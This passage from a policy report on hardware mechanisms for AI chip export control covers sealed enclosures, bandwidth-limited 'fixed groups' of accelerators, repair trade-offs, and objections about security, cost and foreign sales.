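| Board or tray | Guarantee processor in the network card; enclosure around one or several accelerators | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Could be covered | A sealed board or tray stays protected, but an owner could separate an unsealed card | Swap the sealed unit |
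| Server | Enclosure around all eight accelerators | 1–3 years for a tamper-evident version | Could be covered | A removed module loses its protection | Open and reseal under supervision |
| Rack | Enclosure, seals and cameras around the cabinet | 1–3 years, probably the quickest to design | Could be covered | A removed tray loses its protection | Open often, or include spares |

### Fixed groups of chips

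Another proposal, the "fixed set", is an idea from RAND that limits how many accelerators can work together. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, chips connect at full speed only to others in the same group and very slowly to everything else. The owner can still use the group to run finished models for customers, but cannot efficiently combine many groups to train a large model.

Training an AI model requires much faster connections than using it to answer questions. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) uses the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. In training, each copy of the model has to send about 1.3 terabytes of parameter corrections at every step, and a step might take ten seconds. A group of 72 accelerators answering users' questions needs to send only about 1.4 megabytes of text per second. At that rate, sending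 the corrections for one training step would take about 11 days.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested the idea on four A100s in two servers. Their proposed limit on traffic between servers is 1 megabyte per second. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, while answering text questions averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Generating images came closest to the limit without exceeding it, at about 700 kilobytes per second. A training method that communicates less often reduced total traffic to about a hundredth, but its bursts still exceeded the limit.

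The test used small models. The monitoring software ran on machines the owner would control, so an owner could easily falsify its reports. Loading a model also broke the limit, so a real scheme would need an exception for loading. The limit may work less well against reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that consists largely of running the model.

A limit designed around eight accelerators fits eight-GPU servers, but it would divide an NVL72 rack into nine groups of two trays each. The buyer would then lose most of the rack's benefit, since SemiAnalysis got its best results by spreading a model over as many as 32 accelerators.

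If the regulator raised the limit from eight accelerators to 72, each group could do nine times as much computation. At the speed and utilisation in the earlier metering example, eight accelerators perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations in a year and 72 perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴. A rack of 72 could match the computation behind Covenant-72B, the largest published training run over the internet, in about 11 weeks, compared with almost two years for eight accelerators. It would still need more than four years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A limit of 72 would therefore keep the largest training runs out of reach but allow many smaller ones, which no limit on outside connections can prevent.

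Scher and Thiergart give 128 chips as an example of a group, which would fill one 72-chip rack and most of a second. O'Gara and colleagues list the right group size as an open question. A limit on a group's aggregate TPP would last longer than a limit on its number of accelerators, because 72 accelerators become more powerful with each generation. The regulator would also have to adjust how much outside traffic it permits, since a larger group serves more customers.

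The limiter's location also affects which connections it can restrict. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the company Amodo has built a tray-level prototype using network cards with their own processors. In an NVL72, such a card would not restrict NVLink, so the effective group would still be the whole rack. Enforcing a smaller group would require changes to the accelerators or the NVLink switches.

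Fixed groups also make repairs harder. If each accelerator connects only to a list of partners set at the factory, a technician cannot simply install a replacement. O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative, an "adjustable cap", in which each chip checks the identity of the chips it connects to and accepts only as many as a regulator has authorised. This makes repairs easier, but an attacker could target the system for changing the cap. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that defeating a limit on connections might require tampering with far fewer devices than defeating a licence check in every chip.

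### Objections and replies

The stronger designs exist mainly on paper. Ansari finds that security blocks are exposed across the whole chip and that a guarantee processor creates a single point of failure. Ansari also warns that these mechanisms depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that this concentration may not last much longer than it takes to develop them.

Supporters reply that governments can begin with less. Ansari would use chips' existing operation counters for cooperative domestic companies while engineers develop enclosed processors for harder cases. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that is not ready. CNAS (2024) recommended public funding for the research. These replies are reasonable for machines in countries that admit inspectors, but they do not help with hardware already in China.

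A second objection is that a control mechanism gives attackers a new target in every customer's machine. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the Chip Security Act to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip that had built-in government access and was used in only one commercial phone. The government had repeatedly assured people that Clipper was secure, but in 1994 an AT&T researcher revealed a major design flaw.

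Location checks and meters that only report need no kill switch, but offline licensing is meant to stop a chip, and a guarantee processor may also be able to stop one. For these two mechanisms, Petrie relies on shared control of the keys and on licences long enough to outlast a break in communications. Petrie and Aarne add published designs that customers could inspect. These measures reduce the risk, but a serious flaw could still affect every accelerator of the same model, which is a good reason to test such a mechanism on a few thousand machines first.

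The third objection is the loss of foreign sales, which Transformer says is also Nvidia's worry about tracking. Petrie and Aarne suggest that even a 1 to 2 per cent increase in cost might be significant for customers in ordinary use. Some buyers could care more about losing the ability to open their own servers than about the price.

CAIS Action Fund argues that location verification would increase sales, because BIS could approve more exports without allowing more smuggling. Other proposals would make this exchange part of the rules. CNAS suggested that hardware with an agreed set of security features should be exempt from new restrictions. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposed a lower limit on exports to some higher-risk countries. Buyers who accepted hardware with a "High Security" certificate could get additional chips, up to the earlier limit of 1,700.

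That proposal was designed for the AI Diffusion Rule, which no longer applies, but BIS could use the same approach for the licences it now requires for Malaysia, Singapore and other countries. BIS could offer faster approval for sealed trays or for accelerators with licensing firmware. Buyers' choices would then show whether they object more to the mechanism or to waiting for a licence.
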